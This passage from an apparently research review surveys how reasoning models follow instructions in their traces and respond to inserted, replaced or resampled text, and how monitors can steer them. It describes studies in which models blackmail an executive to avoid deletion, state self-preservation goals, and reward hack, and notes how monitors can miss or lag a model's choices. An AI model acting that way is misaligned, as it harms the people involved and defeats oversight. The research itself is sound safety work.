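The results of the proposed remedy, repeating the constraint at the end of the trace, also suggest that distance contributes to the failures, but they were uneven. Qwen3-32B improved considerably, as described above. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of constraints satisfied rose only from 32.26% to 33.14%, while the share of problems solved fell from 51.90% to 30.00%. Repetition also gives the model a second reminder, so even a large improvement doesn't prove that distance was the cause.

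All these experiments measure compliance in the answer, but distance from the instruction is a poor explanation for most failures in the trace. When a model begins its trace with "Okay", no reasoning yet separates it from the instruction. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested also complied far more often in their main response than in their trace, although the response is further from the instruction. Loss of attention may still matter for rules that a model breaks deep into a long trace. Li and colleagues compared attention during the answer, not during the reasoning, so their results don't show whether it does.

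### What training rewards

Reasoning models acquire much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce text like that of its successful attempts. One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

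advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model is told to reason in capitals, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two of four attempts are correct, one in capitals and one in ordinary text. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Training therefore encourages the correct attempt that ignored the instruction as strongly as the one that followed it. If writing in capitals made mistakes slightly more common, training would favour ignoring the instruction.

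Published accounts of training are broadly consistent with this picture. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, rewarding correct answers and the format of the output without directly considering the content of the reasoning. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using GRPO on 3,995 questions, each paired with a way to check the model's output. If the checks covered only the answer, as is usual for such problems, this training did not reward the form of the trace.

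Korbak and colleagues, some of whom work at leading AI companies, write that when training rewards only outcomes, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help reach a correct answer. They also warn that rewarding the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Developers therefore have good reason not to reward it directly, and poor control over the reasoning may be partly a side effect of that choice. Korbak and colleagues add that training can put indirect pressure on the reasoning even when no reward depends on it.

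Rewards are also only one part of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on the model family that includes OLMo-3.1-32B, describes three training stages for its reasoning models. The model learns first from synthetic examples with long reasoning traces, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally from reinforcement learning. In the first stage, it learns to imitate the example traces token by token, including how they begin. A near-universal "Okay" could therefore come mostly from this imitation rather than from the later rewards.

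The data for these stages also included instruction-following tasks, yet OLMo-3.1-32B scored only 0.029 on instructions about its reasoning before any tokens were banned. Training a model to follow instructions evidently isn't enough to make it follow them in its reasoning trace.

Kwon and colleagues offer the training explanation only as a possible cause, but Fu and colleagues tested part of it by training models. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hard accuracy on MathIF from 15.95% to 10.48%. When they added a reward of 0.1 for including the markers around the reasoning, hard accuracy fell only to 14.52%. The added reward made little difference to two versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics.

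This experiment shows that the choice of reward can affect compliance. However, it measured compliance in the answer, and the extra reward was for using the markers, not for obeying the user. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that models can learn to follow instructions in their traces. It is natural to infer that a lack of such training caused the original failures, but the experiments don't show this.

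### Which cause fits which failure

The way Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B usually open their reasoning best explains why they fail at formats that must start immediately, such as capitals, leetspeak, Spanish and numbered sentences. With these formats, changing the first token often changes the rest of the trace.

The same explanation may account for several failures in ReasonIF. A model that opens with "Okay," has already broken an instruction to write in all capitals, write JSON or avoid commas. That would fit the zero scores for capitals and JSON, but Kwon and colleagues tested different models and did not examine how the models' reasoning began. It would not explain why models exceed a word limit or leave out a final disclaimer, because both depend on how the trace ends.

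Also, not all models have a fixed first word. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.6-27B nearly always switch languages when asked, yet Qwen3.6-27B rarely numbers its sentences. Since such models can change their opening for some instructions, something else must explain why they don't for others.

Distance from the instruction is best supported as an explanation for failures in answers that follow a long stretch of reasoning. It could also explain why a model breaks a rule late in its reasoning trace, including a rule to leave something out, but this remains untested.

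Training probably gives rise to the other causes rather than being a separate one. A lack of reward for the form of the reasoning would explain why an instruction has so little influence on the first word, but not why that word is so often "Okay". The model may have copied "Okay" from the example traces it was trained on. Measuring the same model's compliance after each stage of training would help to separate the effects of reward and copying.

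## How do models respond when outside text enters their reasoning?

Models often ignore instructions, and writing text directly into a trace avoids that problem, but the model still has to make use of the text. It must build on a correction and drop whatever the correction contradicts, and it should return to its earlier reasoning when the text is wrong or irrelevant. Most reasoning models learn to reason alone, so their training gives them little practice at either. Li and Goyal tested both abilities in open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Irrelevant text often misled the models, and a correct start from a stronger model rarely helped them solve mathematics problems that they couldn't solve alone.

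### Recovering from a distraction

The first test measures recoverability, the ability to return to the original question after a misleading insertion. Li and Goyal chose questions that a model had answered correctly and cut its trace after 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. They then inserted the phrase "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different question. For example, a model working on 17 × 6 − 20 might have "10 × 6 is 60" in its trace, followed by reasoning about a triangle problem. If it continues with the triangle problem, it will answer the wrong question.

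recoverability = (distracted runs that end in the correct answer) ÷ (all distracted runs)

The main comparison in mathematics used 200 questions that all 15 models had answered correctly in all eight attempts. After the distraction, the models were right 74.9% of the time on average. The 14 models that Li and Goyal also tested on coding averaged 59.1% there. The table shows eight of the models, with all figures in per cent.

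| Model | Mathematics solved unaided | Recoverability, mathematics | Recoverability, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | not tested |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

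A model's skill at solving problems did not reliably predict how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B solved the most mathematics problems unaided but had the second-lowest recovery rate, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. R1-Qwen-1.5B, which solved the fewest problems in both subjects, recovered only 60.6% of the time in mathematics and 40.6% in coding.

Li and Goyal tested whether the models followed the inserted text because it was in their own style. They took the distractions from five other models, and most scores hardly changed. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 97.5%.

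Mean recovery from distractions was lowest at the very start of the trace, at 55.9%, compared with 76.7% a fifth of the way through. Models often begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this helps them return to it later. When they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original trace preserved, mean recovery from distractions at the start rose to 84.5%, and R1-Qwen-32B's rose from 21.0% to 74.5%.

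The restatement may not be the whole explanation. Recovery also rose, to 87.4%, when the distraction came 20% of the way through, although the original trace would normally have included the restatement by then. When the distraction came 80% of the way through, preserving the paragraph slightly lowered mean recovery, from 81.1% to 78.7%.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested deliberate edits and found models much more robust than Li and Goyal did. The nine open-weight models it tested recovered from most kinds of edit almost every time, and larger models generally did better. Much of the difference between the two studies may be because most of these edits affected only one step, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of another trace. An error in a single step is probably less dangerous than a long passage that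 gives the model a different problem to solve.

### Building on a correct start

Li and Goyal's second test measures guidability, the ability to use correct reasoning from a stronger model. They chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They began the model's trace with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B, then let the model continue.

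guidability = (guided runs that end in the correct answer) ÷ (all guided runs)

In mathematics, this test covered ten models, because the other five solved too many of the problems unaided. On the problems that all ten found hard, R1-Qwen-32B had the highest average score, 9.2%. It solved 4.1% of them when given the first fifth of the guide's trace and 14.2% when given the first four fifths. Some of this success may not be due to the guidance, since the problems include ones that a model had solved once in eight attempts without help.

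The 9.2% ceiling applies to an especially hard set. When Li and Goyal selected hard problems for each model separately, R1-Llama-8B had the highest guidability, at 35.0%. But many of the longer insertions already contained the answer. Across the ten models, mean guidability on these separate sets was 26.7%, and 18.6% of the insertions included the correct answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B did not make full use of the answers it was given. With four fifths of the guide's trace, it was right in 43.0% of runs, although 46.2% of the insertions contained the correct answer.

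Unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the obstacle. When models could already solve a problem in all eight attempts, they still solved it at least 98.1% of the time after starting from another model's opening. Using guidance from a model's own teacher, the model whose traces it had been trained on, didn't help either. Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.6% with guidance from its teacher, Qwen3-235B, and 33.4% with guidance from DeepSeek-R1.

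Li and Goyal conclude that the models lack the ability to finish the problems even from a good start. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that guidance from hints and worked examples helps only if the model can carry it out. For example, a hint to use a theorem is of little use to a model that misapplies it.

Coding scores looked much better, reaching 47.3% on the shared set of hard problems and 56.4% on the separate sets. To test whether the models were continuing the guide's reasoning, Li and Goyal closed the trace immediately after the insertion, forcing the models to answer without any reasoning of their own. With four fifths of the guide's trace inserted, R1-Qwen-1.5B was right 66.0% of the time when forced to answer, but only 60.8% when allowed to reason further.

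Short insertions gave clearer evidence of useful collaboration. Given only the first fifth of a guide's reasoning trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% of the coding problems when it could continue reasoning and 10.4% when it had to answer immediately. The model evidently contributed useful reasoning of its own, although part of the gain could come from having more time to reason.

### Stopping, hurrying and changing the question

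People who interrupt a model usually want something simpler than to reason along with it, such as to get an answer now or to correct a mistake in their question. Wu and colleagues tested both cases on mathematics and programming problems, mainly with Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, an open-weight model from Mistral. They call the three main failures reasoning leakage, panic and self-doubt. These names describe patterns in the output and don't imply that a model has feelings.

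When someone closes the reasoning block to force an immediate answer, the model may continue reasoning in the answer itself, which is called reasoning leakage. Accuracy generally rises with the amount of reasoning completed, so an answer forced halfway through is usually still useful. But after an early stop on a hard problem, leakage sometimes made the answer up to ten times as long as usual. In one programming task, about which roads lie on every shortest route, the model filled its code with comments in which it tried one condition after another and repeatedly wrote that it was stuck.

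Requiring the model to begin its answer in a fixed format made its mathematics answers shorter but less accurate, and did not always stop the leakage. In an example about three people's ages, Qwen3-1.7B gave 12 as its answer, then worked through the problem and corrected it to 24, which a program that read only the first answer would have missed.

Panic can follow a milder request to hurry, which leaves the model free to continue reasoning. Wu and colleagues count a case as panic if the model closes its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that someone had won a lottery's grand prize, given that they had won some prize. It had already found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one of those wins the grand prize, so the correct answer was 1/115. After the request to hurry, it ended its reasoning at once,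 made an error in the final division, and answered 1/105.

On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of cases when asked to hurry 30% of the way through its reasoning, but in only 4.6% when asked at 90%. Wu and colleagues also report a comparison in which the larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the 20-billion-parameter version (52.8% against 30.7%). Requests to hurry had little effect on accuracy on easy problems but reduced it by up to 30% on hard ones. A request near the end could lengthen the output, because the model spent tokens discussing the request instead of finishing.

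Changed facts caused the largest losses, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when the update came late. To create these cases, Wu and colleagues altered existing problems and used the update to restore the original version. One altered problem gives a triangle two sides of length 10 and asks for the smallest possible perimeter. The update changes the sides to 8 and asks for the largest perimeter. A model might have succeeded by remembering the original problem from its training data, so the team also ran the altered problems without updates. The models almost never gave the original answers, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their successes.

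When the interruption came 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after such updates. The model questions whether the update is correct and goes back to the original facts. In the programming problem where the jury's lowest score changes from 0 to 1, one model quoted the correction, reread the original statement and went back and forth between the two ranges. It did this even though its general instructions had told it to expect updates from the user. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify these errors, and its labels matched theirs in 88% of the 50 cases they checked by hand.

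Adding the confirming sentence in the model's voice removed the problem on the two easier mathematics sets, and a paraphrase of it worked about as well. The sentence helped less on competition mathematics and programming, and Qwen3 remained particularly fragile in programming. Putting the update in a new user message worked better than inserting it into the trace without the sentence, but slightly worse than inserting it with the sentence.

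With the sentence added, continuing from the interrupted trace usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the total never exceeded 110% of the original reasoning's token count, even when the update came late.

### Accepting good guidance and resisting bad guidance

To be steered well from outside, a model must accept correct text and reject incorrect text. Suppose a monitor inserts 100 corrections, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A model that accepts them all benefits from the 80 but adopts 20 errors, while one that ignores them all avoids the errors but gains nothing from the monitor. High recoverability is therefore not enough to make a model steerable, because a model could achieve it by ignoring all outside text.

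Qwen3-1.7B may be an example. It had the highest recoverability in mathematics in Li and Goyal's tests, but Wu and colleagues found that it lost up to 75% of its accuracy after updates, even on easy problems, where Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B largely kept theirs. The two studies used different questions and insertions, and the small model may have accepted an update but failed to work out its consequences. Still, its success at recovering from distractions didn't carry over to using corrections.

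*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that reason about images as well as text. Inserting incorrect reasoning substantially lowered their accuracy, though several models stayed accurate. The most robust models were also the most inconsistent, which suggests that their accuracy depended little on a reliable chain of thought. If so, inserting good reasoning would also help them little.

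The demands are opposite but compatible. OpenThinker3-7B recovered from 85.6% of distractions in mathematics, and its guidability of 9.1% was almost the highest of the ten models. A model needs a way to tell good text from bad. It can check a product such as 7 × 6, but it can't deduce from the problem whether a user has really changed the jury's lowest score. Wu and colleagues get the model to accept the update by adding a statement that it is genuine, but a false update could include the same statement.

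### Training models to use outside text

Weak recovery can pass from one model to another through training. Li and Goyal fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on correct mathematical traces from three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The students solved similar numbers of problems, but those taught by AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher with the poorest recovery, were significantly worse at recovering. All the training examples ended in correct answers, so the weakness must come from something else in the way the teacher reasons.

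Reinforcement learning repaired much of this damage. Li and Goyal used GRPO, which compares several attempts at each question, to train two of AM-Thinking-32B's students (1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters) after further fine-tuning had stopped helping. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 percentage points, which closed the gap to the students of the other two teachers. Guidability rose by 8.3 to 8.7 points, and ordinary problem-solving by 5.4 to 7.6.

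One possible reason is that fine-tuning on correct traces shows a model only successful reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces failed attempts and earns a reward when it recovers and reaches the right answer. Li and Goyal offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

Their third experiment examined how the choice of training data affects recoverability. LIMO-32B, the model with the lowest recoverability, learned from only 817 carefully selected examples. Li and Goyal therefore trained 3-billion-parameter models on about 600 or 800 selected examples and compared them with models trained on 8,000 or more. The small datasets did not always produce poor recovery, but recoverability varied widely between versions saved at different points in training, even when they solved similar numbers of problems. A developer who chose among them by benchmark score alone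 could easily pick one that recovers poorly.

A more direct approach is to make recovery part of the exercise. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*, began a model's training attempts with part of a wrong solution written by a much weaker model. The model then had to reach the correct answer, and training adjusted only the text it wrote itself. After each round, the method changed the share of the wrong solution shown for each problem:

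new share = old share + 0.2 × (fraction of attempts that recovered − 0.75)

If every attempt succeeds, the share grows by 0.05 and the problem becomes harder. If only half succeed, the share shrinks by 0.05. The share stays between zero and one half.

In one case, the wrong opening gave 193 and 199 as the only possible enrolments for a school. The trained model worked out the range again and found all nine possible values. Across five reasoning benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.2% after this training and 39.6% after ordinary GRPO, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 44.9% and 43.0%. These benchmarks measure ordinary problem-solving, so they are only indirect evidence of better recovery from wrong openings. The training also nearly doubled the average length of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses, from 974 to 1,843 tokens.

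A separate measurement tracked recovery more closely. Inserting the first fifth of a weak model's wrong solution lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, averaged over 1,200 training steps. In the last 200 of those steps, the drop was 3.9 points, so wrong openings still hurt the model's accuracy, but less than they had earlier in training.

When Xu and colleagues trained with openings from the weak model's correct solutions instead, the average scores were 36.6% and 39.6%, below those for ordinary GRPO. This may be because a weak model mostly solves easy problems, so its correct openings teach a stronger model little. Training could therefore still help if it used correct guidance for problems that the learner can't yet solve, which is what the guidability test requires.

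The form of the inserted text matters too. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model can issue a command to return to an earlier step. The software then deletes the failed attempt and inserts a short summary of what went wrong. Examples of when to issue the command did not by themselves teach the model how to continue after such a summary, so the training also included artificial summaries, each followed by a correct continuation. If a monitor always inserts corrections in the same format, its reasoner could be trained to handle them in a similar way.

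Wu and colleagues propose training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and self-doubt, but they have not tried it.

### Redirecting a model in current products

The programming interfaces for closed models did not allow interruptions, so Wu and colleagues tried a rough substitute. They switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write visible reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but the model was much less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence of how it handles interruptions in its normal reasoning. The restriction applies only to outside developers. A company that runs its own model could let users redirect it without giving anyone else access to the trace.

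Some programs for running language models already have simple ways to interrupt a model. Wu and colleagues mention SillyTavern and text-generation-webui, which use improvised methods such as adding a new user message or discarding the trace and starting again.

A program can continuously redirect a model's reasoning without retraining the model. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a research system for spoken conversation in which a controlling program passes the user's interruptions and tool results to an unmodified model while it is reasoning. The program can close the current reasoning block and keep the partial reasoning in memory, so the model doesn't have to start over.

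Agents carry out a task through a series of actions, so an update can arrive partway through. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents that navigate websites, sending updates after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the usual course of the task. An agent interrupted late may have to revise its plan and undo earlier actions, such as a choice already entered on a page. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 nevertheless did best with late updates, apparently because they could keep much of their earlier work and repair the rest. Smaller models did worse the later the update came.

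## Which edits to the reasoning change what the model does?

Inserting a single sentence can change what a reasoning model does, and this tends to work better early in the reasoning trace than late. Researchers disagree about whether the inserted text must be something the model might have written itself.

### Insert, replace or sample again

Every edit interrupts the model, changes its partial trace and lets it continue. Let u be the part of the trace before the latest passage, v that passage, and i the editor's own text. The three basic operations are

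insertion: M(q, u + v + i)

replacement: M(q, u + i)

resampling: M(q, u)

In the earlier arithmetic example, u is "10 × 6 is 60" and v is the mistaken "7 × 6 is 48". Insertion keeps v and adds a hint to recheck it, replacement replaces v with "7 × 6 is 42", and resampling deletes v and lets the model try again. If the mistake is earlier in the reasoning, replacement and resampling usually also discard everything after it, because the model based that text on the old wording.

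Inserted and replaced text is usually off-policy. It can contain anything, including information the model doesn't have or a plan it would never generate, but the model's later reasoning may not use it or may contradict it. Resampled text fits the model's reasoning, but the editor can only choose among sentences the model generates. If the wanted sentence appears with probability p on each attempt, getting it takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 for a probability of 5%.

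### Thinking Intervention

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), released in March of that year, gave an early general description of such edits. It defines an intervention as a function of the prompt and the unfinished trace:

intervene(q, partial r) = "no change", or a new partial trace r′

Under this definition, the new trace r′ can add text to the old one or replace text in it. In the simplest version, a program checks the latest tokens for a trigger and appends a fixed sentence when it finds one. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" or "Hmm", where models often change direction.

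Most of the paper's experiments put the sentence at the start of the trace. For the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, GPT-4o wrote a reminder of each request's constraints, such as avoiding commas. The reminder went either into the prompt or into the trace, where it began with "I should". The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the answer met every constraint. The R1 models are Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

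| Model | No reminder | Reminder in the prompt | Reminder in the trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.08 | 60.99 | 60.99 | 62.85 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.43 | 72.83 | 75.42 | 74.31 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.43 | 75.23 | 77.08 | 77.63 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.30 | 81.33 | 82.26 | 82.44 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.56 | 62.85 | 65.43 | 66.17 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.85 | 82.07 | 80.41 | 82.44 |

Adding the reminder always helped, but its position mattered much less. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points in the prompt and 5.0 points in the trace, a difference of about five of the benchmark's roughly 500 prompts. For R1-Llama-70B, the reminder helped more in the prompt.

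The effects were larger on SEP, a benchmark that hides an irrelevant instruction in the data a model has to process. R1-Qwen-32B ignored the hidden instruction in 34.8% of cases with no warning, 46.2% with a warning in the prompt, 50.2% with one in the reasoning trace, and 66.4% with both. QwQ-32B did better with the warning in the prompt than in the trace (36.2% against 31.4%), and best with both (43.4%). Inserting text into the trace therefore seems more useful when added to a good prompt than when used instead of one.

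Another experiment measured the length of the reasoning as well as the accuracy of the answer. It used a sentence telling the model to solve a mathematics problem without thinking too much. Inserting this sentence at the start of the trace shortened R1-Qwen-32B's average reasoning from 3,101 to 2,388 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.0%. A similar request in the prompt shortened the reasoning to 2,718 tokens, and using both shortened it to 1,891. For QwQ-32B, the inserted sentence alone shortened the reasoning by less than 4%.

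*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* suggests, as an explanation, that a reasoning model attends mostly to its own trace and little to the prompt. In attention maps from the last layer of R1-Qwen-14B for one harmful request, later tokens gave a safety sentence much more attention when it was in the trace than when it was in the prompt. But this is a single example, and the IFEval results show that models make considerable use of reminders in the prompt.

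### Early and late edits

The same paper varied the position of a sentence in which the model describes itself as helpful, respectful and honest. It measured how often R1-Qwen-32B refused the harmful requests in XSTest, a benchmark that mixes them with harmless requests that sound dangerous. With a safety reminder also in the prompt, the model refused about 70% of harmful requests when the sentence came at the start of the reasoning and about 50% when it came later. The paper suggests this is because a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for long enough along a bad path.

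Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured when a model settles on a choice. GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At many points in each reasoning trace, the team forced it to pick one of four moves immediately. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace.

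This choice appeared in the trace only later. Among 753 decisions in which the model also stated its commitment in words, its preference had almost always settled first, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A monitor that waits for the model to state a bad plan may therefore act after the choice has formed. The choice may still be reversible, because when Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from other decisions and forced the model to move, its moves followed the transplanted reasoning. A grid with four possible moves is also much simpler than most tasks where a monitor would be useful.

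### A small model as editor

A fixed sentence stays the same regardless of what the model has written so far. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* therefore also tried a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as an editor. Its task was to rewrite the trace of the larger R1-Qwen-32B so that it would not lead to harmful output.

On XSTest, the hand-written sentence generally did better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, except when the prompt contained no safety instruction. On SORRY-Bench, a larger set of unsafe requests, the hand-written sentence did better with all four prompts, though by less than 3 percentage points. The editor also required running a second model.

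This is weak evidence against model editors in general. The editor had one broad aim, to make the trace safe, and a fixed sentence could serve that aim whatever the trace contained. An editor would have more of an advantage where the right correction depends on the particular mistake.

### Text the model would have written

Small mismatches in style seem to have little effect. When the inserted sentence began "You are" instead of "I am", the results on XSTest changed by less than 3 percentage points. In one trace, the model continued in the second person for a sentence and then switched back to "I".

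In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger disadvantage for off-policy text. They adapted a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

To try to discourage blackmail, researchers inserted short sentences into the model's reasoning, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For the on-policy versions, the model doing the reasoning wrote possible next sentences, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while on-policy sentences lowered it substantially, in some cases to zero.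 The results were similar when the sentences were inserted at random positions.

The immediate effects differed much less. In the blackmail scenario, the text around the insertion showed a change of plan for 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones. A change of plan can also be for the worse. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model's reasoning moved from the executive's passcode to the option of telling colleagues about his affair. A monitor that checked only whether its insertion produced a visible reaction would have counted this as a success.

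In mathematics, handwritten text had stronger immediate effects than resampled text. Only 9.2% of the handwritten text had no visible effect, compared with 32.3% of the resampled text. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily remove the idea, because the model may write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until no similar sentence appeared in the rest of the trace. They then compared the outcomes:

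effect = KL(outcomes when the idea is absent ‖ outcomes when the sentence is present)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect. Deleting the most alarming sentence in a trace may therefore make the trace look safer without changing what the model does.

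### Targeted replacement, random insertion and resampling

An informal comparison posted on an online forum in 2026 reached almost the opposite conclusion about off-policy text. It tested three kinds of edit in five settings, with three models in total. The settings included a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek-R1 and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

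For targeted replacement, a program searched the trace for listed words, including "leverage" and "pressure" for blackmail, and "cheat" and the file name "expected.json" for reward hacking. When it found one, it cut the trace there, added a prepared steering phrase and let the model continue. Resampling used the same word lists but had the model rewrite the passage, up to ten times, until the word was gone. Random insertion did not search for listed words and instead added the prepared text after any word with a small fixed probability.

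Random insertion generally worked best, though replacement did better on reward hacking. Resampling had little effect in any setting, even with more interventions. Editing also improved on prompts that the researchers had already optimised, although they had tested each candidate prompt with only about five runs.

The poor result for resampling seems to contradict Macar and colleagues, who also included a version of DeepSeek-R1 in their blackmail experiments. But the two procedures select different text. Suppose that a model's next sentence proposes a threat using the word "leverage" 60% of the time, proposes the same threat in other words 30% of the time, and questions the plan 10% of the time. Rejecting every sentence with "leverage" leaves

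P(threat) = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

Removing the word takes 2.5 attempts on average, but the model still usually proposes the threat. Keeping only a sentence that questions the plan takes ten attempts on average and removes the threat from that sentence every time. The forum comparison used the first procedure, and most of its removals needed only one or two attempts. Macar and colleagues used the second, and they consider the computation it requires the main obstacle to using it in real time.

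The earlier text can also leave a model with few alternatives. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls a sentence overdetermined when resampling tends to produce something similar. Resampling a calculation usually produced another calculation, while resampling a sentence that proposed a plan more often produced a different kind of sentence. Resampling is therefore most promising where the model could plausibly have continued differently.

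The different results for off-policy text are harder to explain. Macar and colleagues inserted brief, often vague sentences, while the forum comparison used prepared steering text and could insert it several times. Repetition or more direct wording may have overcome the model's tendency to ignore off-policy text. Neither study compared the two kinds of text using equally strong wording and the same number of edits.

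### Does timing matter?

A monitor that detects the right moment for a reminder may still be useful, even if reminders at random points work better than reminders at carefully chosen ones. The forum comparison tested word lists, which are a crude form of detection. Its researchers examined 30 failures of targeted replacement in one setting. In 83% of them, the program missed the idea because the model used words that weren't on the list. In the other 17%, the reasoning followed the edits but the final answer did not match the reasoning. Better detection might have prevented many of the failures in the first group, but it would not have prevented those in the second.

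Random insertion also had two advantages unrelated to randomness. It usually made every edit it was allowed, whereas the other methods acted only when a listed word appeared. It also tended to act early, because the chance of an insertion was 0.0067 per word, or one every 150 words on average, and 150 words was about a tenth of a typical trace. With a limit of two insertions, both would on average occur within the first fifth of the trace. The model may not have settled on a course of action by then, while a word such as "leverage" might appear only after it has.

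The reward-hacking result suggests that detection can be worthwhile. The researchers think this may be because "expected.json" and "cheat" predicted the unwanted behaviour better than the words they used in other settings. This remains a guess, because only one of the five settings produced such a result.

Random insertion also works only if the same text is appropriate anywhere in the trace, as a reminder to consider what is ethical would be. A correction such as "7 × 6 is 42" is useful only if the model has made that mistake. A monitor therefore has to find a factual or logical error before it can supply the correction, even if the exact timing matters little.

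Untargeted text may make the model worse at the rest of its work. The forum comparison measured the share of runs with the desired behaviour and did not report whether the reminders had this effect. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* found a harmful side effect from a longer and stricter safety sentence at the start of every trace. Refusals of harmful requests on XSTest rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell by more than 10 points. A monitor that intervened only when necessary could avoid some of this loss.

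Random insertion is still a useful baseline, including for safety monitors that time their insertions. A fair test would use the same text, the same number of edits and similar depths in the trace for both methods. The forum comparison did not control for all of these, and it covered so few models that its ranking of the methods may not hold for others.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* advises providers to weigh the risk that attackers could misuse this access before letting users edit a model's reasoning through a public interface.

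## How can a program check and correct reasoning while it is being written?

A program can find a specific mistake in a model's reasoning trace when the task has explicit rules and the program can recover the relevant facts from the trace. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds such mistakes and prompts the model to correct them. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B completed 87.7% of a set of telecom customer-service tasks with the system and 32.2% without it. Most of the gain came from checks that were not in the written policy the system started from.

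### Rules and verdicts

A policy is a text in ordinary language that sets out how to do a task. Bhat and colleagues treat it as a set of rules, π₁ to πₙ. Each rule takes the trace up to step k and gives one of three verdicts:

π(trace up to step k) = T (satisfied), F (violated) or U (unknown)

The trace here includes the final answer and any tool calls, which are commands that look up or change something outside the model. Under one telecom rule, a customer can add at most 2 GB of data. The verdict is U until the model tries to add data. A call that adds 1 GB changes the verdict to T, and a call that adds 3 GB changes it to F.

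A trace complies with the policy if no rule is ever violated:

πⱼ(trace up to step k) ≠ F, for every rule j and every step k

The system should either produce a compliant trace or give no answer. If it is still unknown at the end whether the trace followed a rule, that doesn't count as a violation, so a trace can count as compliant even when a rule couldn't be checked.

A model can also be accurate without complying with the policy. The telecom policy lists checks that the model must make before it changes a customer's data plan, but the benchmark counts the task as a success if the change is right, even if the model skipped those checks.

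### Getting the facts out of the trace

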